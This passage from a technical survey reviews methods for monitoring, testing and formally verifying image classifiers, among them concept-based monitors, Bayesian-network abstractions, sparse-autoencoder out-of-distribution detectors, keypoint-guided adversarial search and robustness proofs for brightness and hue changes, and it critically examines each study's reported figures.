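| FAB attack | 68.3% | 95.0% |
| FGSM attack | 74.0% | 94.3% |
| Mixture of attacks | 63.1% | 84.7% |
| PGD, limit on the total change | 9.7% | 91.7% |
| Ordinary misclassification | 16.3% | 95.1% |

The low figure for PGD with a limit on the total change matters little, because the network still classified 96.3% of those altered images correctly. The other attack results are promising, but Hu and colleagues built the heatmaps from examples of the same attacks and chose the threshold of 0.6 because it gave the highest accuracy. An attacker who knew about the monitor could try to fool both the network and the monitor. *Attack logics, not outputs* (Dankworth and Schwalbe, 2025) cites earlier work in which small changes to images misled concept-based tools.

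The results for ordinary mistakes are confusing. The study's introduction gives an accuracy of about 80% for both kinds of defect, but its table gives an overall detection rate of 16.3%. The rates for individual classes range from 50% to 100%, so the overall figure can't be any average of them, and the study doesn't explain how it was calculated. There were also only about 40 misclassified images to test on, roughly four per class.

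With either set of rates, most alarms would be false. ResNet18 makes about 327 mistakes in 10,000 images. With the overall rates, the monitor would catch 53 of them and raise about 470 false alarms. With the class averages of roughly 74% and 72%, it would catch about 240 and raise about 2,700 false alarms.

Running CLIP alongside the network and raising an alarm when the two disagree would work much better. It would have caught at least 145 of the 163 mistakes in the test set, with false alarms on about 42 of some 4,800 correct answers. Hu and colleagues reject this option because CLIP needs too much computation at run time, whereas the heatmap method needs only the map. A simpler monitor could also use the map, by comparing the network's answer with the zero-shot class of the mapped vector. It would have caught at least the 84 head errors, about half of all mistakes, and Hu and colleagues'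 counts suggest false alarms on at most about 2% of correct answers.

*Fighting AI with AI* (Mavridou, Gopinath and Păsăreanu, 2025) proposes a larger set of tools that includes the map, the heatmaps and a monitor for image sequences. In its example, a rover must keep moving along a path until it reaches a traffic cone. The monitor treats "on path" and "cone encountered" as true of an image if CLIP's similarity score for the phrase exceeds 0.4, then checks the sequence against a temporal formula. The paper presents this as a research idea and gives no error rates, which would depend heavily on the threshold.

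### What the proofs take for granted

Mangal and colleagues state that their verification is sound only with respect to the concept map. As with FGA rules, only data can show whether the vector called "wheels" tracks wheels in photographs.

Their statistical validation only partly addresses this question, because it checks whether images of trucks satisfy the predicates for trucks. A map that preserved only the class of an image would pass. It would send every truck to the same "typical truck" vector, and "wheels" would be stronger than "ears" even in a photograph that showed only the cab. This is a real risk with RIVAL10, where attributes and classes are closely linked. Moayeri and colleagues report that a linear classifier can predict the class from the human attribute labels with 94.5% accuracy. A stricter test would take only trucks and use RIVAL10's existing labels to check whether "wheels"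 is stronger in the images where wheels are visible.

CLIP's weaknesses also affect these specifications. Dankworth and Schwalbe object that words are ambiguous and that CLIP may confuse terms for things that look alike, such as "circle" and "octagon". Moayeri and colleagues note that CLIP's text encoder often ignores negation, so an engineer should write "not" in the formula rather than in the caption. Hu and colleagues found that their version of CLIP had a robust accuracy of only 14.8% under changes in brightness, which is a serious problem for a camera on a car or an aircraft.

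Phrases that combine several concepts are risky too. According to *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025), CLIP's image vectors record which attribute belongs to which object, but comparing them with text loses this information. A picture of a red car beside a blue truck might therefore score highly for "red truck". Safety requirements often depend on such combinations, as in "a vehicle in the same lane".

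Dankworth and Schwalbe suggest going back to labelled examples. They would train a small linear classifier for each concept at whichever layer represents it best, since simple shapes may be clearer in early layers than in the late one that the map uses. They would then search for small changes to an image that make the network violate a rule such as

red and octagonal ⇒ stop sign

Here the concepts are in the precondition, where a safety requirement needs them. Con_spec can express such rules too. But the proposal requires labelling again, and its search is a test rather than a proof. The proposal is a position paper and has no experiments yet.

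### Does the network use the concept?

As with other probes, the truck specification can detect a concept that is present in the network but unused. It therefore doesn't establish that the network predicts "truck" for the right reasons, although Mangal and colleagues read it as a check of this. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) makes the same objection to the affine map. In its example, comparing the whole mapped vector with text gives "cushions" as the explanation for a prediction of "cat". The cushions are prominent in the picture but irrelevant to the prediction. The paper's method first finds the few neurons that contribute most to the prediction and generates an artificial image that activates them strongly. It then maps that image's vector into CLIP's space, and the explanation becomes "whisker spots".

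Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, test for use directly by erasing concepts. They carry an image's vector into CLIP's space, remove some concepts, carry the result back with a second map, and see whether the network's answer changes. For a single concept with a direction c of length 1, the simplest erasure is

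r = z − (z · c) c

After this step, r is at right angles to c, so the concept's strength is zero. Their version for many concepts keeps the other concepts at their original strength. They also correct another weakness of the earlier work. CLIP's image and text vectors lie in separate parts of the space, so they subtract each group's average before comparing the two groups. Without this correction, a concept whose text vector lies near the image vectors would seem strong in every image.

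They look for two kinds of explanation. An abductive explanation is a smallest set of concepts that preserves the network's answer when all the others are erased. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set whose erasure changes the answer. A vocabulary of 300 concepts has 2³⁰⁰ possible sets, so they assume that restoring a concept never turns the network's original answer into a different one. This lets them test a set with a single run of the network's head. They offer experimental evidence for the assumption, but the explanations are guaranteed to be correct only where it holds.

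Canizales and colleagues tested CLIP, ResNet18 and another image network, VGG19, on RIVAL10 and on satellite pictures. In most cases, ten or fewer explanations covered every image in a group, such as all correctly classified deer. Some explanations include background concepts. For example, "forest" alone could be enough to preserve the answer "deer", and "harbour" the answer "ship". A strength predicate for deer would not reveal this, because "horns" might be stronger than "wheels" whether or not the network relied on horns.

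Canizales and colleagues used a language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to judge which concepts were relevant. Most explanations leaned towards relevant concepts, but many were only partly plausible. One common explanation for ships consisted of "boat", "sausage", "wreck" and "sea", while "fairy" and "coal" appeared for annual crops. The tested network in these examples was CLIP itself, which needs no map to its own space, so the odd concepts must come from CLIP's representations or from the erasure. VGG19 had the least plausible explanations, and the researchers suspect that the maps are the cause. An engineer who gets a strange explanation for a network that needs a map would still have to find out whether the network or the map caused it.

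## Hidden features found without human labels

Some methods search a network's activations for structure without starting from a label or phrase, and name what they find later or not at all. Their features are groups of neurons or weighted sums of activations, which may not match anything a person could point to in an image.

### Searching a region layer by layer

*Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016; conference version 2017) used such features to make an exhaustive search feasible. Its tool, DLV, starts from one image and looks for small changes that change the class the network assigns. It raises or lowers chosen activations in fixed steps, staying within a region around their original values. If the class never changes, DLV moves to the next layer and searches again with finer steps.

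A small example shows why the later layers help. A network with two inputs classified points as above or below a curve. DLV tried the point (3.59, 1.11) and eight points one unit away from it. All nine got the same class, although the class changes inside the square they form. DLV then stepped through the values of two neurons in the first hidden layer and found a change of class.

The number of combinations to check grows exponentially with the number of neurons. Twenty neurons with two possible values each have 2²⁰ combinations, just over a million. Huang and colleagues therefore divide the neurons into small groups, which they call features, and search each group separately. Two groups of ten need only 2 × 2¹⁰ = 2,048 checks. DLV picks the neurons whose activations are furthest from the layer's average, because changing them seems more likely to change the class. Huang and colleagues do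 not check whether a group corresponds to something recognizable, such as a wheel or a shadow.

Huang and colleagues write that their framework is guaranteed to find a misclassification in the region if one exists. This holds only if the steps are minimal, or so small that the class cannot change and change back between two neighbouring points. They concede that computing such steps is impractical, although pixels take whole-number values, which limits how fine the steps need to be. They also loosened the condition linking steps in one layer to those in the next, because the exact version took too much computation.

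Searching the groups separately also assumes that the features are independent. Suppose a network changes its answer when A + B exceeds 3, and A and B both start at 1 and can rise to 1.8. Raising either one alone gives a sum of 2.8, so two separate searches find nothing, but raising both gives 3.6, which changes the answer.

Finally, DLV's verdict covers only the neurons it selected. On VGG16, a large photograph classifier, DLV could change up to 20,000 of the second layer's 3,211,264 activations. After 6,346 changes, VGG16 classified one street sign as a "bird house". DLV reported another sign safe after exploring about 0.6% of the layer.

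On 500 MNIST digits, DLV found a misclassification for 52.3% of the images when it could change 75 neurons, and for 98% when it could change 450. JSMA, an attack that uses the network's derivatives to choose which pixels to change, succeeded on 99% and needed much smaller changes (an average distance of 0.11, compared with 0.27 for DLV with 450 neurons). Nearly all the images on which DLV failed with 75 neurons were therefore still vulnerable to some other small change.

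### From activations to a Bayesian network

*Abstraction and Symbolic Execution of Deep Neural Networks with Bayesian Approximation* (Berthier, Alshareef and colleagues, 2021) summarises a whole dataset's activations in a much smaller model, a Bayesian network. A Bayesian network is a set of variables with tables that give the probability of each variable's values, given the values of the variables before it.

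The method runs the training images through the neural network and reduces each chosen layer to a few weighted sums of its neurons' values, called components. Principal component analysis (PCA) picks the sums that vary most across the images, while independent component analysis (ICA) picks sums that are as independent of one another as possible, and neither needs labels. The method then divides each component's range into intervals, for example of equal width or with equal numbers of images. Finally, it counts how often each interval occurs, both overall and after each combination of intervals in the previous layer.

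Here is a toy case with invented numbers. A network has two layers, and each is reduced to one component. The first layer's component is u = 0.6N₁ + 0.8N₂, so an image with activations 3 and 1 has u = 2.6. Let u be "low" below 5 and "high" otherwise, and cut the second layer's component, v, in the same way at 3. The 100 training images fall out like this:

| | v low | v high |
|---|---|---|
| u low | 50 | 30 |
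| u high | 0 | 20 |

The probability that u is low is 0.8, and if u is low, the probability that v is low is 50/80 = 0.625. (The neural network is deterministic, and probabilities appear only because u leaves out much of the information in the first layer.) The probability that both are low is therefore 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The probability that u is high and v is low is 0.2 × 0 = 0, so a run-time monitor would report such an image as an outlier.

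The same tables can measure how much a test suite covers. Feature coverage is the share of each component's intervals that the tests reach often enough, averaged over the components. Suppose that ten test images all have u low, while v is low for six and high for four. They reach one of u's two intervals and both of v's, so

feature coverage = (1/2 + 2/2) / 2 = 75%

and the engineer should look for tests with u high.

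Feature-dependence coverage counts combinations across neighbouring layers. The training images produce three of the four combinations in the table, or 75%. The measure treats combinations with a second-layer interval that no test reaches as covered, because feature coverage has already counted those gaps. A single image with both components low would therefore also score 75%, if we count combinations without data as missing. Berthier and colleagues multiply this measure by feature coverage to account for those gaps, which gives 75% for the full training set and 37.5% for the single image.

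To create a new test, their tool picks an interval that the suite has not reached and an existing test whose component value is close to it. It then solves a linear program to find the smallest pixel change that should move the component into the interval. If the new image is close to the original but gets a different class, it counts as an adversarial example.

### Results of the generated tests

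Berthier and colleagues ran the generator 360 times for each of two coverage targets on small MNIST networks, with up to 100 attempts per run and 10, 100 or 1,000 starting images. For feature coverage, 10% to 60% of attempts produced a new test. Coverage rose in jumps, often separated by long plateaus, and more tests did not reliably raise it. The choice between PCA and ICA made no visible difference. The generated images often missed the intended interval because of approximations in the method.

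The runs produced adversarial examples, most of them when the tool added an open-ended interval on each side of a component's range. These outer intervals are defined to contain no training images. Berthier and colleagues did not compare the number of errors with the number from random changes or an ordinary attack, so it is unclear how much the components helped.

Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues (2023), in *Weight-based Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the exercise on Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). Only two of 256 runs reached full coverage, and final coverage was typically about 87%. The researchers worry that the remaining 13% might contain vital parts of the network. But when the outer intervals count towards coverage, full coverage requires component values outside the range of all the training images, which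 a sensible test suite may never produce. Many runs started at 33% and stayed there, as one would expect if each component had one inner interval and two outer ones.

### Ranking the components

*Quantifying the Importance of Latent Features in Neural Networks* (Alshareef, Berthier and colleagues, 2022) ranks components by how much the training images' probabilities change when every image is moved to a neighbouring interval of one component. In the toy case, moving u changes the probabilities of 50 images from 0.5 to 0, 30 from 0.3 to 0.2 and 20 from 0.2 to 0.3, an average absolute change of 0.30. Moving v gives an average of 0.20, so u ranks higher.

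The 2022 paper turns these distances into weights by taking exponentials, which makes the weights depend on the units. In its example with six components, the correlation distances range from 0.142 to 0.448, but the weights range only from 0.141 to 0.192. With mean squared error, the distances are around 0.000002, so all six weights would be practically equal. With the sum of absolute changes, which ranges from 150 to 360, one component would get almost all the weight, and not the one that ranks first by correlation distance. The 2023 paper instead makes the weights proportional to the distances. In the toy case, this gives u 60% of the weight and v 40%, and the test suite's coverage falls from 75% to 70%.

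A more basic problem is that the distances describe the Bayesian network and do not directly measure the neural network's answers. Alshareef and colleagues acknowledge that their scheme does not relate the components to the neural network's decisions. In *A Semantic Testing Approach for Deep Neural Networks Using Bayesian Network Abstraction*, Alshareef (2023) later extended the Bayesian network to predict class labels and found that disturbing different components affected the Bayesian network's accuracy by different amounts. This is closer to what an engineer wants to know, but it still tests the Bayesian network. Changing the component inside the neural network would be a better test.

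The 2022 study also tested whether the Bayesian network responds to real distortions. It used six adversarial attacks to alter 10,000 test images each for an MNIST network and a CIFAR-10 network, then compared the images' probabilities before and after. With suitable settings, the attacks shifted the probabilities, though the two by Carlini and Wagner did not always do so. How the intervals were cut mattered more than how the components were found.

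This is some evidence that three components per layer preserve useful information. It is weaker evidence that a monitor would work, because the study compared whole sets of images and did not measure false alarms on single ones. The tables were also fitted with little data. Three components with ten intervals each have 1,000 combinations, so a component in the next layer, with its own ten intervals, needs a table with 10,000 entries. Alshareef and colleagues used 20,000 images, an average of two per entry. Many zeros may therefore reflect a shortage of data, and a monitor that rejects every image with zero probability could reject many ordinary ones.

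There is also little evidence that weights improve test generation. In the one comparison that the 2023 paper describes in detail, unweighted coverage rose from 80.95% to 84.13% (from 51 to 53 of 63 intervals). Weighted coverage rose from 84.09% to 89.64%, but the weighted run reached only three new intervals. It found three adversarial examples, and the unweighted run found one. The two percentages measure different things, so a higher weighted score does not in itself mean a better test suite.

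### Sparse autoencoders as monitors

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to reconstruct another network's activations from a few learned directions, called SAE features. Its encoder turns the activations into a usually long list z with at most k nonzero entries, and its decoder approximates the activations from z. Each entry is the strength of one direction. An SAE has thousands of directions and uses different ones for different images, whereas PCA describes every image with the same few components. Researchers hope that each direction will therefore represent one recognisable thing.

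In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) use SAEs to detect images unlike the training data. They train one SAE at each of several layers and store the average z for each class. At each of these layers, the monitor calculates the cosine similarity between a new image's z and the average z for the predicted class. It raises an alarm if the mean similarity over the layers is low.

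Oh, Shin and Kim (2026), in *Sparsity as a Key*, use a single SAE with 7,680 directions, of which 128 are active for any image. They look at the directions that are usually strongest for the predicted class and turn their strengths into shares that add up to 1. If Pᵢ is the new image's share for direction i and Qᵢ the class average's share, the alarm score is

Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ / Qᵢ)

This is zero when the two profiles match. Training the SAE on 1.28 million images took about 17 minutes on one graphics card.

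Both studies compared their monitors with simpler methods, and both used five of the same sets of unfamiliar photographs. The table averages their published results over those five sets. "Accepted" is the share of unfamiliar images that a method accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of familiar ones. AUROC is the chance that a method scores a familiar image as more familiar than an unfamiliar one. Guessing would give 50%.

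| Network | Method | Accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | SAE, Karmacharya and colleagues | 38.8% | 88.9% |
| ViT | SAE, Oh and colleagues | 41.0% | 87.3% |
| ViT | RMDS | 43.4–43.8% | 87.5–87.6% |
| ResNet-50 | SAE, Karmacharya and colleagues | 46.7% | 84.0% |
| ResNet-50 | ViM | 44.1% | 83.9% |
| Swin | SAE, Oh and colleagues | 43.6% | 86.0% |
| Swin | RMDS | 44.1% | 87.1% |

RMDS measures how far an image's activations are from the class averages, and ViM combines the class scores with information from the layer before them. Neither needs an SAE. The SAE monitors have a modest advantage on ViT and no clear advantage on the other two networks. On ResNet-50, using the highest class score alone gives an AUROC of 84.3%, slightly above the SAE's.

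The published averages give a somewhat different impression. Karmacharya and colleagues report a larger lead on ViT because they include three further datasets of digits, clothing and medical images, on which their monitor does especially well. For Swin, the averages in Oh and colleagues' table put RMDS ahead on accepted images, 41.37% to 43.99%, but do not match the table's figures for the groups of datasets.

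Some of the benefit on ViT may come from using several layers. When Karmacharya and colleagues added earlier layers to a nearest-neighbour method, that method improved more than the SAE monitor did but still performed worse overall. All the methods struggle with unfamiliar images that resemble familiar classes. On the hardest set, the SAE monitor on ViT accepted 83.8% of the images, and the best simple method accepted 84.0%.

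Both monitors work without anyone interpreting their directions, and Oh and colleagues left theirs unnamed. Karmacharya and colleagues had the vision-language model GPT-5.5 write a short description of each direction, such as "white and brown dogs", based on the 25 images that activated it most strongly. GPT-5.5 then judged whether the descriptions of a new image's most active directions fitted the image. It found that they fitted more often for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. This is encouraging, but the same model wrote and judged the descriptions, and it was told to reject one only if it was clearly wrong.

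### Coverage measured with sparse features

Research on using SAE features to choose tests and measure coverage mostly concerns language models. *BehaviorBox* (2025) trains an SAE on word vectors joined to language models' probabilities, to find kinds of text on which one model does better than another. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) compares benchmarks by the SAE features they activate. It counts a benchmark as redundant if many of its questions activate the same features, and two benchmarks as similar if the sets of features they activate overlap. This could avoid the need to run many models on every benchmark.

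*Less is Enough* (2026) defines a dataset's coverage by the task-relevant SAE features it activates, and uses the missing features to guide the writing of new examples. The paper proves that its coverage measure is exact, while clustering gives only an approximation. This result follows from defining coverage in terms of SAE features, so it doesn't show that those features are the right things to cover.

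The total number of features is also a questionable baseline for test coverage, because no test suite can cover a feature that never activates. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) measured the share of features that a set of prompts activated at least once. With thousands of prompts, this share exceeded 99% in several SAEs for a model's first layer, but it was lower in those for deeper layers, probably because some features are rare or dead.

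The list of features can also change between training runs. According to *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points learn substantially different features, while Lan and colleagues found that the spaces these features span remain similar. This matters more for coverage than for monitoring. A monitor's similarity score may barely change if the same space is divided differently, but a coverage report that "feature 812 is untested" may have no counterpart in the next run. Engineers could train several SAEs and keep only the coverage gaps that appear in all of them.

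Good scores on the usual quality tests do not prove that the features are real. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out that nobody knows a language model's true features. When it scored the same SAE repeatedly with different random seeds, the relative spread of the scores differed between benchmarks by a factor of nearly 100. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proposes comparing trained SAEs with versions in which key parts keep their random starting values. The same comparison would be useful for coverage, because if random directions revealed equally useful gaps in a test suite, there would be little reason to train an SAE.

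### What an unnamed feature can be used for

An analysis without labels can cover far more images, and it doesn't require anyone to guess in advance which features matter. It could also help with conditions missing from the data. For example, a monitor of unfamiliar activations might flag a runway image taken at night, for which FGA had no rule. Nobody seems to have tried this on TaxiNet.

Safety requirements are harder to express with PCA components. An interval on a component is a linear condition, which suits a solver well, so an engineer could try to prove that the position error is small whenever component 2 is between 3 and 5. But no safety requirement is written in terms of component 2, which might combine shadows with the aircraft's heading, since PCA finds directions of high variation without separating their causes.

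Naming the features afterwards brings back some of the labelling work. Karmacharya and colleagues used four SAEs with 2,048 directions each for ViT, which gives up to 8,192 features to describe. A vision-language model can write the descriptions with little human effort, but a description based on the 25 images that activate a feature most strongly does not show how the feature behaves on images that activate it less, or how many pictures of white and brown dogs it misses. To use such a feature in a requirement, an engineer would still have to label a sample of images and measure precision and recall, as for a labelled feature rule. Only the few features that turn out to be useful need this work.

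## Features read from the input image

An ordinary image-processing algorithm or a formula can compute some features directly from the picture, without labels or hidden activations. In 2018, Wicker and colleagues used keypoints as features and looked for small changes near them that make a network misclassify the picture. In later work on verification, a feature is often a way a picture can change, such as in hue or brightness.

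### From keypoints to pixels

The SIFT (scale-invariant feature transform) algorithm finds the keypoints, which are distinctive light or dark spots. For each spot it returns a position, a size and a response strength, which measures how clearly the spot stands out. SIFT usually finds the same spots in an enlarged or rotated copy of the picture.

Wicker and colleagues turn the keypoints into a probability for each pixel. They place a bell curve over every keypoint, make it wider for larger keypoints, and weight it by the keypoint's share of the total response strength. With three keypoints of strength 6, 3 and 1, the weights are 60%, 30% and 10%. Pixels near strong keypoints are the most likely to be chosen, but every pixel has some chance. (The published formula multiplies the bell curves, which would give a single peak somewhere between the keypoints. A mixture adds them, so this is presumably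 a misprint.)

Wicker and colleagues consider SIFT a reasonable proxy for human perception. In their October 2017 preprint, they also included a perception-based term in the distance between two images. They dropped this term from the published version, where the distance depends only on differences in pixel values.

### The search as a game

The method treats the search for a misclassification as a game in which two players take turns. Player I picks a keypoint, and player II picks pixels near it and raises or lowers their values. In the experiments, each move changed one pixel to its highest or lowest possible value. A game ends when the network's classification changes or the image is too far from the original. The reward is 1 divided by the distance from the original, so a misclassification after four changes earns 1/4.

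Player II can help player I, work against it, or choose at random. In the experiments it helped, so both players looked for the smallest change.

There are too many possible games to try them all. Wicker and colleagues put the number of states at roughly 1,000²⁰ even for small pictures. They therefore use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of moves in repeated rounds. Each round follows the tree downwards, favouring moves that have earned high rewards or have rarely been tried. It then adds new moves at the end of that path, plays random games from there, and updates the average reward of every move on the path. Users can stop the search at any time and keep the best result so far.

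This needs only the network's answers, so a tester can use it on a network whose weights are secret.

### Results in 2018

Wicker and colleagues gave the search one minute per picture on 1,000 pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10. They compared it with published figures for CW (by Carlini and Wagner) and JSMA, two attacks that need access to the network. Later that year, Wu, Wicker and colleagues tested the tool again alongside its successor, DeepGame, in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018). The table gives the average number of changes needed for a misclassification.

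| Method | MNIST, first test | CIFAR-10, first test | MNIST, retest | CIFAR-10, retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keypoint search | 14.1 | 9 | 27.96 | 9.19 |
| CW | 8.5 | 5.8 | 7.07 | 3.52 |
| JSMA | 17–20 | 20–25 | 33.86 | 19.61 |
| DeepGame | – | – | 6.11 | 2.86 |

In the first test, the CIFAR-10 figure for CW counted pixels, while the others counted colour values, three per pixel, so it was unclear which method was better. The retest counted pixels for all of them, and CW clearly needed fewer changes. The keypoint search needed twice as many changes on MNIST as in the first test. The networks and pictures were different, so chance may have made the first figure low or the second high, but an average that varies this much is a poor basis for ranking attacks. DeepGame's good results came from a setting that gives no guarantees.

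Neither comparison includes a search that picks pixels at random, so we can't tell how much the keypoints helped.

Wicker and colleagues also tested a network that had won a competition to recognise traffic lights in dashboard-camera pictures, with an accuracy above 90%. Changing an average of 4.85 of a picture's 37,632 colour values changed the network's classification, and finding those changes took about 0.3 seconds per picture. They then took 500 pictures that the network had not classified as green and made it classify all of them as green, with an average of 3.23 changes. In one case, changing a single pixel switched the classification from red to green with 90% confidence. Few natural events change a picture in this way, though a stuck pixel in the camera would have a similar effect.

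Wicker and colleagues also printed an altered picture of a traffic light and photographed it from several angles and distances. The object detector YOLO still mistook the light for things like an oven or a microwave. They attribute this to SIFT's invariance to scale and rotation, but that invariance concerns where SIFT finds keypoints, not how YOLO responds to them. The photographs show that such errors can persist when the viewpoint changes, but a few photographs of one print are too little evidence to tell how often this happens.

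### How far away is the nearest failure?

A search that finds no misclassification does not prove that none exists, so Wu and colleagues tried to find upper and lower bounds on the distance from the original picture to the nearest misclassified one. They call this distance the maximum safe radius, since the network cannot make the error in question on any closer picture.

They also divided the picture into separate regions, which they call features, and asked how much one would have to change within each. In their example, an attacker needs to change three pixels in the sky, three in the cat, four in the trees or five in the grass. The most robust feature is the grass, so the feature robustness is 5. An attacker with a budget of four pixels who may alter only the grass cannot succeed. (This is the simpler of their two definitions. In the full version, player I picks a new feature at every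 turn and tries to prevent a misclassification.)

The maximum safe radius in this example is 2, smaller than for any single region, because an attacker can combine pixels from different regions. DLV, the layer-by-layer search, can miss this kind of failure when it searches groups of neurons separately.

### From a finite grid to a guarantee

There are infinitely many pictures near the original if pixel values can vary continuously. To reduce them to a finite number, Wu and colleagues assume a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how fast the network's scores can change:

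|N(x′, c) − N(x, c)| ≤ K · ‖x′ − x‖

N(x, c) is the score for class c. Suppose K is 1 for every class and the top score for some picture is 0.6 above the second-highest. Changing the picture by a distance of 0.3 can lower the top score by at most 0.3 and raise the second-highest by at most 0.3, so the network gives the same answer everywhere within that distance.

One can therefore check a grid of pictures whose pixel values are spaced τ apart. No picture with n pixels is more than ½τ√n from the grid in Euclidean distance. For an MNIST digit, which has 784 pixels, this bound is 14τ, so a safe distance of 0.3 would require steps of about 0.02, or nearly 50 values per pixel. The number of pictures in the grid grows exponentially with the number of pixels.

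Wu and colleagues prove that, if every grid point in a region has a large enough gap between its scores, the nearest misclassification on the grid is at most ½τ√n further away than the true nearest one. On MNIST, each grid point must keep its class out to a distance of 14τ, but its nearest neighbours are only τ away, so all grid points in the region must share a class. The condition can therefore hold only if the region contains no misclassified picture. Meeting the condition is enough to prove a small region safe, but it does not give an error bound for a misclassification that the search has already found.

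DeepGame calculates the upper and lower bounds on the safe radius separately. Any misclassified picture gives an upper bound, and Monte Carlo tree search looks for closer and closer ones. For the lower bound, the A* algorithm works outwards through the grid, using the Lipschitz bound to estimate the remaining distance without overestimating it. Once it has explored everything up to some distance without finding a misclassification, that distance is the new lower bound.

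The upper and lower bounds meet in theory, but they remain far apart in the published examples. For a handwritten 4, the upper bound was 2.84, more than 200 times the lower bound of 0.012, even though some A* steps took hours. For a CIFAR-10 picture of a ship, divided into ten features, the bounds on feature robustness were 1.75 and 0.48 after three rounds.

Researchers are still working on proofs for changes to a few pixels. *FocusBranch* (2026) takes the set of pictures that differ from the original in at most a given number of pixels and divides it into smaller sets that together cover it exactly. If a verifier proves every smaller set safe, the whole set is safe.

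### Ranges of a named change

The problem becomes much smaller if the picture can vary in only one way. In 2022, Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen, in *Boosting Robustness Verification of Semantic Feature Neighborhoods*, considered changes in brightness, contrast, hue, saturation and lightness. For a picture x and a change f, they define the neighbourhood

{ f(x, δ) : 0 ≤ δ ≤ δ_max }

where δ is the size of the change and f(x, 0) is the original picture. The property to prove is that the network gives the same answer throughout. However many pixels the picture has, only δ varies.

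Some changes of this kind can be checked without a solver because, as *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (2017) points out, they can produce only a limited number of distinct pictures. For example, one kind of blur replaces each pixel with the average of a square around it. The side of the square is a whole number of pixels, so a picture of 224 by 224 pixels has only 223 blurred versions. Running the network on all of them checks every possible blur of this kind for that picture, without access to the network's weights.

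Brightness and hue vary continuously, so verifiers have to handle ranges of values. Many accept only boxes, which don't capture how pixels vary together. Suppose a picture has two pixels, both with a value of 0.4, and the network's answer changes if the first exceeds the second by more than 0.06. Increasing the brightness adds the same δ, up to 0.2, to both pixels, so the answer never changes. But the box lets each pixel vary independently from 0.4 to 0.6, so it contains (0.6, 0.4), a false counterexample that no change in brightness can produce.

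If we cut the range of δ into four pieces, the pixels in each can differ by at most 0.05, and the verifier can prove all four. We can also add a layer in front of the network that calculates the picture from δ, which preserves the connection between pixels. Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen do both, because the layer alone is not enough for deep networks and large ranges.

### Choosing the size of the pieces

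Uniform splitting fixes the size of the pieces in advance, so they can be too large to pass the check or so small that checking them all wastes time. Branch-and-bound starts with the whole range and halves any piece that fails. In the two-pixel example, it would need seven checks, three of which would fail.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen's tool, VeeP, instead predicts a good size for the next piece from the results of the last few. It fits two curves:

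range proved per second ≈ a · δ · e^(−bδ)

guaranteed margin ≈ c + d · e^(gδ)

The margin is the minimum lead over the other classes that the verifier can guarantee for the correct class, and the proof succeeds if it is positive. VeeP chooses the δ with the highest speed among those with a positive predicted margin. In one ImageNet example, the target was a brightness change of 0.2. The first two pieces had preset sizes of 0.0001 and 0.001. VeeP then chose 0.0028, and the proof barely succeeded, with a margin of 0.01. The next piece was 0.0025. At that size, the whole range would take about 80 pieces.

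If the proof fails even for a piece of size 0.00001, VeeP stops and treats that piece as containing a misclassification. The piece may not contain one, since the underlying verifier can fail to prove a true property, but the range already proved remains valid.

Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen set each target at the smallest change for which a separate search had found a misclassification. A result of 100% in the table therefore means that the proof extended up to that change.

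| Network and change | VeeP | Branch-and-bound | Uniform splitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, brightness | 100% in 0.5 min | 100% in 1.2 min | 98% in 4 min |
| MNIST, brightness and contrast | 99% in 26 min | 98% in 35 min | 81% in 77 min |
| CIFAR-10, hue | 99% in 28 min | 62% in 59 min | 77% in 49 min |
| ImageNet (small AlexNet), hue | 78% in 41 min | 25% in 67 min | 37% in 68 min |
| ImageNet (small AlexNet), lightness | 93% in 65 min | 17% in 83 min | 52% in 71 min |
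| ImageNet (AlexNet), brightness | 92% in 130 min | 6% in 180 min | not tested |

These are averages over 50 pictures run on one graphics card, except for the last row, which is an average over ten pictures run on eight cards. Without a time limit, VeeP was 4.4 times as fast as branch-and-bound and 10.2 times as fast as uniform splitting.

The proofs come far closer to the known failures than DeepGame's lower bounds did, mainly because the question is much narrower. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks had also gone through adversarial training, which makes networks more robust, so an ordinary network might fail after a smaller change.

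Adding a second change greatly increases the time, which rose from half a minute to 26 minutes on the MNIST network in the table. With uniform splitting, the number of pieces multiplies with each added change. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) divides ranges of rotation, contrast and brightness into four to ten parts each, which gives 4³ = 64 to 10³ = 1,000 checks per picture.

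A single unproved piece also leaves the whole range unproved. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (2021) divided a range of rotations up to 40 degrees in either direction into 200 pieces for each MNIST digit. The verifier proved 82.1% of the pieces but the full range for only 15% of the digits.

### Moving the camera

Changes in brightness and hue don't move objects in an image, but the turns and shifts of a camera on an aircraft do. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) presents a verifier for such camera movements. It works for flat surfaces, such as runways and road signs, because a known formula (a homography) relates any two views of a flat surface.

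As the camera turns, the value of each pixel follows an irregular curve. The method draws straight lines above and below the curve, then uses a Lipschitz bound to move them until they are certain to enclose it. A solver called VENUS then checks the network on all images whose pixel values lie between these lines.

On 100 MNIST digits, the share that the verifier could prove robust fell quickly as the range of sideways turns grew:

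| Largest turn | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proved robust | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% |

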